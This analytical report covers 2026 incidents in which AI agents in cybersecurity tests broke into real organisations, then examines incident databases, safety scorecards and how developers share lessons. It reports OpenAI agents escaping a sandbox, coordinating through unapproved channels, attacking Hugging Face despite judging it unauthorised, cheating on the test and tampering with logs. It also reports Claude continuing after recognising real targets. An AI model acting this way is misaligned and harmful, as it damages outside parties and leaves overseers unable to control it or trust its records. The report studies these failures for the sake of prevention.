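On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in the company's own network on 19 July, and staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had been taking an internal hacking test and had gone looking for the answers.

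Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July. Reviewers went through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They found suspicious transcripts on the first day, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests. By 24 July they had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest dating from April. On 27 July Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside testing firm whose environments Claude had been working in. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

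Anthropic wrote that it began the review "in response to this incident", referring to OpenAI's. Outsiders can hardly expect better evidence that one developer learned from another's failure. The closest parallel in the earlier cases is xAI's citation of OpenAI's post on flattery.

Anthropic learned little more from OpenAI than that a model had got online during a test that should have kept it offline. Developers usually learn little from another company's failure without knowing its cause, but Anthropic had kept records of its own tests and could search them for the same failure. It didn't need to know how OpenAI's models had got online, and Claude turned out to have done so for a different reason.

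OpenAI's speed also mattered. It published a preliminary account on 21 July and its full technical report 36 days later. If it had published nothing before the full report, Anthropic would probably have started looking in late August, and the faulty tests might have kept running until then.

On the other hand, Anthropic already had the evidence and could have run the same search at any time since April. OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, found the review and quick disclosure encouraging but the apparent lack of live monitoring concerning.

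OpenAI's disclosure may also have made it easier for Anthropic to publish. Both companies were preparing for stock market listings, Nolan notes, so a story about rogue models could have been expensive for either. Because Anthropic published second, it could compare itself with a rival whose case looked worse. It praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed how its own incidents differed.

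### What went wrong at Irregular

Irregular runs security tests for several leading developers, often thousands of simulations within two or three days. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines did have access, and neither company had noticed. When Claude came across real systems, it usually assumed they were part of the exercise.

For one scenario, Irregular invented a company name that happened to match a real web domain, so some models targeted the real company. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude reached a database at that company containing several hundred rows of live data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm's staff had checked the name but missed the domain, which was not widely known.

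Irregular also explains why nobody noticed the incidents for so long. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in. Ordinary monitoring tools look for signs of an attack, but nearly everything the model does in a hacking test is an attack, so the tools flag legitimate behaviour too.

The companies' explanations differ slightly. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration, but also to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Irregular said that the access was unintentional, but added that realistic tests sometimes need the internet. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests, which typically had internet access, were supposed to run. If somebody chose a wrong setting, other developers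 should check every route to the internet before a test begins. If the two sides had different tests in mind, a technical check might find nothing wrong, and both sides would need to agree on a written setup. Irregular's list of lessons allows for both explanations, promising clearer documentation of each test and a fresh check of every invented name before each run.

Irregular and Anthropic contradict each other more plainly about the extent of the fault. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, a developer that retired only the scenario with the unlucky name would have left the open connection in place in the others.

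Outside experts thought Irregular's account was poor. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* points out that it gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, noted that it gave several explanations for the name coincidence: human error, an obscure domain, and new domains appearing after a test has been designed. He argued that only one could be the real cause, and that rechecking names would directly address only the last. He also said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," objecting that it gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes, and offered no way to verify them.

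### How the Hugging Face breach differed

Press accounts conflict on whether Irregular was also involved in the Hugging Face breach, but the companies' own reports indicate that it was not. OpenAI said the breach resulted from an internal test in its own research environment. In a 4 August post about a separate incident at Irregular, OpenAI (2026) said that incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. Irregular traces all its customers' cases to the issue that Anthropic made public on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI had taken responsibility for the breach. The confusion is understandable because OpenAI disclosed the two incidents only two weeks apart.

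The causes were also different. OpenAI's models escaped a restricted sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas at Irregular the way out was already open. OpenAI's agents also cooperated through unapproved channels, and some attacked Hugging Face after reasoning that this was probably unauthorised.

Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. That seems fair for most of what happened, since Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. It fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on each time. Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real, but convinced itself otherwise. Of the three models, only the newest, an internal research model, stopped when it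 found evidence that its target was real, and Anthropic admits that it too went further than it should have. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. It was also judging its own product, and said it was arranging for METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, to review the incidents.

### How the news reached the other developers

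Irregular's other customers apparently didn't have to find the flaw themselves. After working on the problem with one customer, evidently Anthropic, Irregular shut down the faulty test and went through its logs. On 29 July it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had got online in the same way and exploited a real website. OpenAI's 21 July disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, which in turn led to the discovery of a second incident at OpenAI that OpenAI had not reported.

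| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July | Its own security alert, 19 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic (Irregular) | From April | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI (Irregular) | Not published | Irregular, 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Meta (Irregular) | Not published | Probably Irregular, late July | 5 August, from the press |
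| Google (Irregular) | May | Irregular, late July | 18 September, from the press |

Meta's case became public when Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that, according to her sources, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident later that day, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. In a 7 August letter to Mark Zuckerberg questioning Meta's safeguards, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the company's disclosure to 5 August, but Fortune (2026) puts the first report on 6 August. An Irregular spokesperson called the incident the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed, as quoted in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

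In the data-leak cases, an outside researcher often had to take the same flaw to one company after another. Here the companies shared a supplier, which could notify all of them and fix the flaw for all of them once it learned of it. By 7 August Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tested and did not plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain the models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

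Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent check, but because four of them shared a tester, one mistake by that firm exposed all four. Irregular sent private notices only to its customers, so developers that used another tester or built their own tests had to rely on what the companies published. Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no date.

Their public accounts were incomplete. In an August post, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not commented publicly by then, though Irregular has since confirmed that Gemini was affected by the same issue. Readers at the time would have thought the flaw had affected only three developers.

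### Google's silence

Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Google found out at the end of July and did not think it had to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them and 50 days after Anthropic's post.

Google explained that its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini mistook the websites for part of its test, and in each case it stopped before doing further damage. Google told the three companies. It also notified the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, which does not say whether any law required it to.

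Security professionals had rejected this kind of reasoning in August, before Google's cases came out. They complained that AI companies' disclosures fell short of what the rest of the technology industry expects, and The Record noted that the companies attacked had never agreed to be targets. Woodward made a related point about Irregular's assurance that no customer's systems had been breached, which was probably true but left out the third parties whose systems were breached. Google's argument also leaves out that Gemini stopped only after it had gained access.

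Other developers probably missed little technical information because of Google's silence. By the time Google knew about the flaw, Anthropic was about to publish a long description of it, and Irregular was already making repairs. But Google withheld useful evidence. Anthropic had seen only one model stop on its own and was unsure how much that meant, while Google had three cases in which, by its account, Gemini stopped. If Google had published the transcripts, other developers could have examined when Gemini identified its targets as real and whether anything in its training explained why it stopped.

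### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic now argues that test environments, including those built by outside firms, need the same security as any other system its models run in, not only a check of their internet connection. Developers had treated these environments as low-risk because everything inside them was fictional. Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more strictly. It said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but such tests deliberately remove those safeguards.

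Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Meta and Google have not described any such search of their own, and the public record suggests that they learned of the failure from Irregular. OpenAI was already reviewing its models' activity because of Hugging Face. In August it promised to review how it works with outside testers and to bring national institutes, evaluators and rival developers together to agree on safer practices.

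One of Anthropic's proposed remedies was to state clearly in Claude's instructions which systems were in scope. Anthropic suggested that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if its instructions had done this. A test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run that same week gives some reason to doubt that.

AISI began the test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests. The instructions named the networks the models could attack and listed several off-limits systems. The models still went beyond the test in 19 recorded events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models, evidently Anthropic's, since MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) names the two developers. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained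 the activity within about an hour.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in such tests, so OpenAI's news about a leaking sandbox didn't apply directly. Anthropic's advice about instructions came out too late. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions did not cover how the models could use the open internet, which AISI thinks may have contributed to the incidents. Better instructions might have helped, but a list of targets was not enough. In a blog post that CyberScoop quoted, AISI wrote that the models had acted "to an extent and severity that we did not anticipate", and it changed its testing protocols afterwards. The Record presents AISI's report as an example for Irregular to follow, because AISI named the models, counted the incidents, gave times and committed to an independent review.

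### What OpenAI and its investigators published in August

On 26 August, OpenAI released its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, which had a history of more than two months. Agents in a training run had begun leaving each other messages on 12 May and first got unintended internet access on 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the managers who handled it didn't know about the messages or what they meant. They repaired the system and restarted the hacking tests, and by 8 July agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

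OpenAI's staff thus failed for more than five weeks to tell other teams about a symptom that Anthropic picked up from a public post in two days. The comparison is a little unfair, since in late May the symptom looked like an oddity in a training run, and by 21 July it had a famous victim. Still, the pattern was the same at Microsoft and Google, where teams building new assistants repeated leaks that the companies' security staff had already dealt with elsewhere.

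The part of OpenAI's account most useful to other developers may be its explanation of why the agents went so far. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the breach. OpenAI concluded that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks as they tried harder. Any developer can check its own tests for tasks that no model has solved, and watch what its models do when they get stuck.

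METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published a 91-page analysis the same day, at OpenAI's request. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they point out. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a short summary that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Some tried to tamper with logs.

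That last finding limits how far other developers can rely on Anthropic's approach, which depends on accurate records of what the models did. In most runs, Claude thought it was following instructions, so it had no reason to hide anything. A model that knew it was breaking the rules might leave less accurate records.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the late-May sighting and the question of why it never reached the people in charge, so the public has only OpenAI's account of both. METR has since called for deeper independent investigations that would trace a model's misbehaviour back to its training and check whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. It acknowledges that these could take weeks or months, and suggests quicker,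 narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Did the failures stop?

Irregular says it has fixed all known issues, and nobody has reported a new case from its tests, so developers whose models got online through its environments are probably safe from that fault. It's less clear that they are safe from the wider problem of models attacking real systems while trying to finish a task.

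In September another OpenAI incident came to light. Earlier in the year, a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, in events that closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks. Because this was an earlier failure, it doesn't show whether OpenAI's new safeguards work. But it weakens OpenAI's claim to openness, and it suggests that the company sometimes publishes faster when an outside victim has already gone public, as Hugging Face had. If OpenAI had reported the wiki incident promptly, a rival might have had a reason to search its own records sooner.

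ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic has disclosed a fourth hacking incident, after one of its researchers resigned over safety concerns. If the incident happened before late July, the review of 141,006 runs either missed it or wasn't designed to find that kind of case. If it happened later, the changes Anthropic made after its first three incidents did not prevent it.

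## What incident databases and company scorecards show

Incident databases and company scorecards cover far more than a few well-documented cases, which cannot show how often developers learn from each other. The databases collect reports of AI failures so that others can avoid repeating them, and the scorecards grade developers on their safety practices, including how much information they share.

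### How the databases work

The founders of the AI Incident Database got the idea from aviation accident records and hoped that product managers, risk officers and engineers would use it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, on its website, and editors review it. Each entry groups the reports about one event. Richards and colleagues list the fields in an entry as a date, a short description, and the alleged developer, deployer and victims, but there is no field for the cause or the remedy.

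Most submitters have sent in one report, but a handful have sent hundreds, and the most active are current or former editors of the database. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stop looking for articles on an incident when new ones add nothing or when they run out of time. The number of reports in an entry is therefore a poor measure of how much attention a failure received.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect news articles, group them into events, and write the summaries and classifications. The monitor therefore doesn't depend on a few submitters, but the software makes other mistakes. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) combines Grok's antisemitic replies with a story about Grok mistaking a clip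 from a *Hunger Games* film for one from a different film. The software also classified some articles about Grok's remarks on Democrats and Hollywood executives as an incident, others as a hazard that might lead to harm, and others as background information.

Both databases depend on press coverage, which tends to favor surprising or controversial events, and the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language reports. A chatbot that praises Hitler will be included, but a data leak that a researcher staged on their own account may not be, and a near miss that a company kept private can't be. Neither database could have included Gemini's break-ins of May 2026 until the press reported them in September.

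### Looking up Bing and Grok

The AI Incident Database's *Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users* would give an engineer at a rival company a one-sentence description of the Sydney failure. According to the entry, the chatbot tended to make up facts and imitate emotions through an unintended persona in long conversations. The entry names Microsoft as the harmed party and does not mention the users Sydney threatened. Software classified the failure as "overreliance and unsafe use", an odd label for threats made by the chatbot itself.

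The cause and remedy appear only in the six pages the entry links to, chiefly Microsoft's post announcing the cap on chat length. An engineer who opened the right link would have found a usable lesson. But the entry doesn't link to Microsoft's earlier post, which warned about tone, and that was the part of the lesson xAI could have used.

The AI Incident Database's entry on Grok, *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X*, is longer but not much more helpful. It links to 34 reports, but its summary gives no cause. The only remedies it mentions are that X deleted some posts and that xAI announced new content filters. Only a New York Times article at the end of the list reports that xAI blamed a code update.

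The entry also lists similar incidents. The editors chose Grok's "white genocide" episode from May, and a text-matching tool added a 2015 case of racist photo labels, a story about Facebook's fact checks, and Tay. Bing is not on the list, although Microsoft and xAI had both blamed their chatbots' failures on copying users' tone. Matching descriptions finds failures that look alike, but a developer trying to prevent a failure needs to find others with the same cause.

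The OECD's records give even less detail. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, attributes Claude's break-ins to "misconfigured test environments" and lists strengthened security protocols among the responses, but does not explain what Anthropic or Irregular had set up wrongly. It gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", though Claude's task was to attack. The entry could alert another developer to the problem, but that developer would have to read Anthropic's own post to act on it.

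### How often companies respond

Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. They then read every report on the 48 incidents (5 per cent) that had at least one report tagged as a response.

The editors began tagging responses in 2023. They meant the tag for official public statements by the companies responsible, ideally explaining what had happened, why, and how they would prevent it from happening again. But only five of the 163 tagged reports fit that definition. Some of the others quoted remarks that companies had made to journalists or regulators, often blaming someone else. Others described the reactions of victims, campaigners or lawmakers. No company appeared to have submitted an official response itself.

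The newer Grok entry has the same problem. Fifteen of its 34 reports carry the response label, and all fifteen are news articles.

The 5 per cent figure covers only the responses that the editors found and tagged, and companies have probably explained more of their failures than that. Richards and colleagues conclude that the official responses conveyed nothing about what the companies were learning, which is too harsh for companies' public explanations in general. Microsoft gave a cause and a remedy in its post on long Bing chats, and the paper's own appendix lists Bing among the cases with a response. For the Gemini pictures, the paper covers only Google's short statement on X, but Google also explained in a blog post how its tuning had gone wrong. The missing explanations still count against the database as a way to share lessons, because an engineer searching there would not find them.

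They found no responses from the large technology companies in one common type of case, where another business had built a product on one of those companies' language models. Both companies may have contributed to such a failure, so other developers would need to hear from both.

Public reports can teach a lot when an incident has been properly investigated. Richards and colleagues cite Carl Macrae's 2022 study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, which identified 24 sources of risk. Macrae drew on published reports by official investigators. Most incidents in the database have no such reports.

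### Do developers consult other people's failures?

The database is intended partly for people who build software on models trained by others. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of these developers for about an hour each, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 incidents from the database by the concerns raised in the interviews. An incident could fall under more than one concern.

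| Concern | Interviewees who raised it, out of 16 | Average importance in the survey, from 1 to 5 | Share of incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Problems in the data used to adapt a model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
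| Private data leaking from a model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |

The two concerns that developers rated highest in the survey account for few of the incidents in the database. Gao and colleagues take the many misuse cases as a sign that developers pay misuse too little attention. They also note that the database reflects what users see, which leaves out most problems with data. The leaks support this second point. The database had 18 incidents of leaked private data by January 2025, while researchers had by then reported the image flaw alone in nine products, from major assistants to business tools. Developers who worry about leaks may know of problems that the database doesn't record.

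The study lists 15 things that developers do to prevent failures, such as filtering a model's output, testing it and keeping documentation. The list does not include reading about other companies' failures. Half of the interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models and data to have taken precautions, and one said that with a model from Meta "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Another admitted to dealing mainly with "the problems that I see".

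This suggests, but doesn't prove, that few of these developers study other people's failures systematically. The paper's sample questions cover what people worried about and did at each stage of a project, so someone who had read about Sydney and tested for it might have mentioned only the testing. The participants also worked mostly on ordinary commercial and open-source software, so the results are weak evidence about staff at OpenAI or Google. The "knowledge transfer gap" that Gao and colleagues describe is between researchers and regulators on one side and software developers on the other. They suggest studying which kinds of information about failures help developers most.

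### What the scorecards grade

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, weighting the indicators as they thought right, and the index averages their grades. The table shows the results for information sharing and what the institute's evidence sheet for the previous edition recorded about companies' procedures for reporting serious incidents.

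| Company | Information sharing, July 2026 | Incident-reporting procedures, previous edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B+ | No information found |
| OpenAI | B- | No information found |
| Google DeepMind | B- | No information found |
| Meta | D+ | No information found |
| Z.ai | D | Chinese legal duties; its own emergency plan |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | Chinese legal duties |
| xAI | D | No information found |
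| DeepSeek | D- | Chinese legal duties |
| Mistral | D- | Not covered |

A company could earn a B+ for information sharing without a known procedure for reporting incidents because only one of the ten indicators in that area concerns incident reports. Others cover publishing system prompts, signing voluntary commitments, answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. These may all be worthwhile, but rivals can't learn from them why a chatbot failed.

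The evidence on sharing between companies is even less informative. The sheet repeats the same paragraph for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta about an agreement to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, and adds that details of its use are unclear. The July grades also predate the summer's main disclosures, so the reviewers could not give Anthropic credit for publishing its three break-ins or mark Google down for not disclosing Gemini's.

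*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on promises that developers began making in July 2023. Its items on information sharing cover whether a company shares information with other companies and with governments, whether a forum for this exists, and whether the forum shares information on risks. The researchers used only what the companies had published. They point out that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof, and may not be free to reveal what it has told others. A company with a low score may therefore share nothing, or share a lot in private.

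*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies disclose about their models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. The researchers' explanation is that these companies don't want to do badly on the index and gain little by standing out, so their similar scores may not be a sign that they learn from each other. Scores also depended heavily on effort, as companies that wrote their own transparency reports did considerably better.

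### Policies are not prevention

When two companies publish the same safety rule, a scorecard can show at most that both adopted it. It can't show that the second company took the rule from the first, since a regulator or campaign group may have asked both for it, or the scorecard itself may have prompted the change. It also can't show whether staff follow the rule. The passage on incident databases in xAI's framework, for example, doesn't show whether engineers check them.

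Comparing companies' grades with their number of recorded failures cannot fill this gap, because a company's openness affects both. In August 2026, Google's record looked cleaner than Anthropic's only because Google had not disclosed its break-ins.

A study that measured prevention would have to test products directly, including those that had never failed in public. It would start with a flaw that one company had fixed quietly and planned to disclose later, as happened with several of the image leaks. Suppose that 20 assistants could have the flaw, and that 17 still have it when the first company finishes its repair. Three months later, when that company publishes its account, 16 have it, and three months after that, 11 do. One company fixed the flaw in the three months before publication and five did in the three months after, so if nothing else changed, publication probably led to about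 four of the later fixes.

The researchers would then ask the five companies for internal records showing who read the account, when, and what they changed because of it. Without these records, the researchers couldn't tell a company that had read the account from one that had just heard from an outside researcher. They would also need to test each company's later products, since Microsoft and Google both repeated the image leak in new assistants after fixing it in an older one.

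This would work best for flaws that researchers can trigger at will. Failures like those in Irregular's tests are too rare for it. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers who ran 1,000 simulations of a company's model would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. They would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance, and would have to repeat them for every company and every date.

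Getting access to the records might be even harder. Even METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request, could examine only one week of events. A study of prevention would need months of records, including some from companies where nothing had gone wrong and that had little reason to give outsiders access.

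## Open and informal channels between developers

Anthropic's search of its hacking tests and xAI's warning about flattery are two of the clearest cases of one developer learning from another's failure. Both began with public posts on OpenAI's website. Developers can also learn from each other's research, people they hire, and evaluators who work for several companies, and by testing each other's models.

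### Two accounts of one failure

OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May. The table compares the two.

| | 29 April | 2 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Too much weight on short-term user feedback | Several changes, including a new signal from users' ratings, jointly weakened the main reward signal |
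| Why the checks missed it | No explanation | No launch test measured flattery, and test users' approval outweighed the experts' doubts |
| New checks | More user testing, broader evaluations | Tests for flattery; personality problems can block a launch; an optional early testing phase |
| Other remedies | New system prompts, a choice of default personalities | Announcing even small updates, along with their known limitations |

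A rival that had read only the April account might have changed how it used customer feedback or let users choose a personality, but it would have had no reason to review how it decides to launch a model. The May account covers OpenAI's launch decision in detail. It also mentions that some OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that this work was not yet part of the launch process.

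OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, but the company had no launch test for it. Any developer with similar rules could quickly check for the same gap. OpenAI also wrote that it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and that they had seldom blocked a launch directly. Competitors could compare this fairly frank admission with their own practice.

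In its May account, OpenAI did not publish its new tests or the weights of its reward signals, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Another developer would learn from the account that users' ratings can make a model too agreeable, but not how much weight on those ratings is too much.

Other companies' post-mortems are detailed about different things. In July 2025 xAI named the exact instructions it blamed for Grok's outburst, which is more precise than anything OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o, but xAI explained much less than OpenAI did about why its checks had failed. Microsoft gave exact numbers for its limit on Bing chats but explained the cause only briefly.

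Developers do read these posts, though not always the most useful one. xAI's August 2025 framework cited OpenAI's April account, although OpenAI had published a longer one in May. If xAI's staff read only the April post, they missed the May post's explanation of how a company can launch a model despite doubts about it.

### Published research

A research paper can describe the cause of a failure, or a remedy, in terms that apply beyond one company's product. Tests seem especially easy to reuse, because a second developer can run them without knowing how the first one trained its model. For example, xAI measured Grok 4's flattery with a test that Anthropic researchers devised. Anthropic has since worked to release more of its tests for other developers to use, according to Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

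Research on personas is closer to the failures of Sydney and Grok. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to measure a model's character from its internal activity, using what they called persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a technical guide, outlines the method. A researcher starts with a plain description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. An automated procedure then compares the model's activity in two groups of replies, those that show the trait and those that don't:

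persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result is a vector, a direction inside the model along which the trait gets stronger. Suppose flattering replies average 3 along this direction and ordinary replies average 1. If a model's ordinary replies averaged 2.6 after a new round of training, its developer would have a warning before any user complained. The developer can also subtract a multiple of the vector while the model runs, which weakens the trait without retraining.

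OpenAI could have used a measurement like this in April 2025, when it had no launch test for flattery. But someone has to describe the trait first, and OpenAI had not told its hands-on testers to look for flattery, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The method would also be of limited use against a persona that nobody has anticipated.

Other researchers have built on the work on persona vectors. One group used the same procedure to make ten vectors, two for each of the five personality dimensions that psychologists commonly use, and showed that adding the vectors together can control several traits at once. Lu and colleagues used a related technique that kept models from Google, Meta and Alibaba within their normal assistant range. No rival developer appears to have said that it uses persona vectors in a product, so the evidence is limited to research use.

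Sometimes a paper repeats a lesson that has been public for years. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Forty-five months earlier, Microsoft had blamed long chats for Bing's behaviour. Anthropic had been running long test conversations since at least 2025, so the advice was probably meant for other developers, some of whom evidently still needed it.

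### People who change employers

An engineer who moves to a competitor may know things that no company publishes, such as which remedies failed and which warnings managers ignored. In principle, the engineer can explain a failure's symptom, cause and remedy to new colleagues and answer their questions.

The best-known staff move between developers led to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, was commercialising the technology too quickly, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. He left in 2021 with his sister Daniela and about a dozen other employees, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*. Their view of OpenAI's pace clearly influenced the company they founded, but they left before ChatGPT existed,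 so they can't have brought any lessons from running it.

A less flattering example is the former OpenAI employee whom xAI blamed for the unapproved change to Grok's prompt in February 2025. xAI's head of engineering implied that the employee had brought a bad habit from OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the employee learned it there, and the claim was convenient for a competitor. Still, people do carry habits from one employer to the next, and those habits may be bad.

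Staff moves may well be the most important of these channels, but there is hardly any evidence about them. An engineer who worked on GPT-4o might join another company and suggest testing its next model for flattery. The engineer would probably owe OpenAI confidentiality and have good reason not to say where the idea came from. Outsiders would see at most a new test in a system card, and they couldn't tell whether the company had come up with it independently.

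### Evaluators who work for several developers

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request, also works with Anthropic. In October 2025 it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review alongside its own. METR's staff have therefore seen unpublished material from two competing companies.

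Shared evaluators could tell other developers about a failure's cause and remedy as well as its symptoms, but only to the extent that each developer lets them see and repeat that information. The best-documented example is the warning that the testing firm Irregular gave its other customers in July 2026.

An evaluator can also spread a lesson without breaking a confidence. If it sees a model misbehave at one company, it can add a test for that behaviour to the set it runs everywhere. Another company could then find and fix the same problem in its own model without knowing that a rival's failure prompted the test. This probably happens, since testers reuse their best tests, but it leaves no public evidence.

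Independent evaluators may soon get more access to AI companies. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving them the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, Mint reported. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress consider making such embedded evaluators mandatory. It adds that no new laws had followed his September proposals. An organisation with evaluators inside several companies would be well placed to notice the same failure in two of them, but a confidentiality clause in its contracts could prevent it from warning a third.

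### Testing a rival's models

A developer can learn about a competitor's model by paying to use it. OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models, according to *Anthropic revokes OpenAI access to Claude*. Unnamed sources said that the prompts covered child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, and that the results helped OpenAI adjust its own models. If so, OpenAI may have learned as much from Claude's good behaviour as from its failures. The testing also depended on Anthropic allowing access, which it later revoked.

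In June and early July 2025, the two companies tested each other's models by agreement. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models through the developer API, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters so the tests could run. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user and invented unusual situations from 250 starting prompts. Its main scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude graded the transcripts, generally without being told which model it was grading. OpenAI used tests it had already developed for its own models (OpenAI, 2025).

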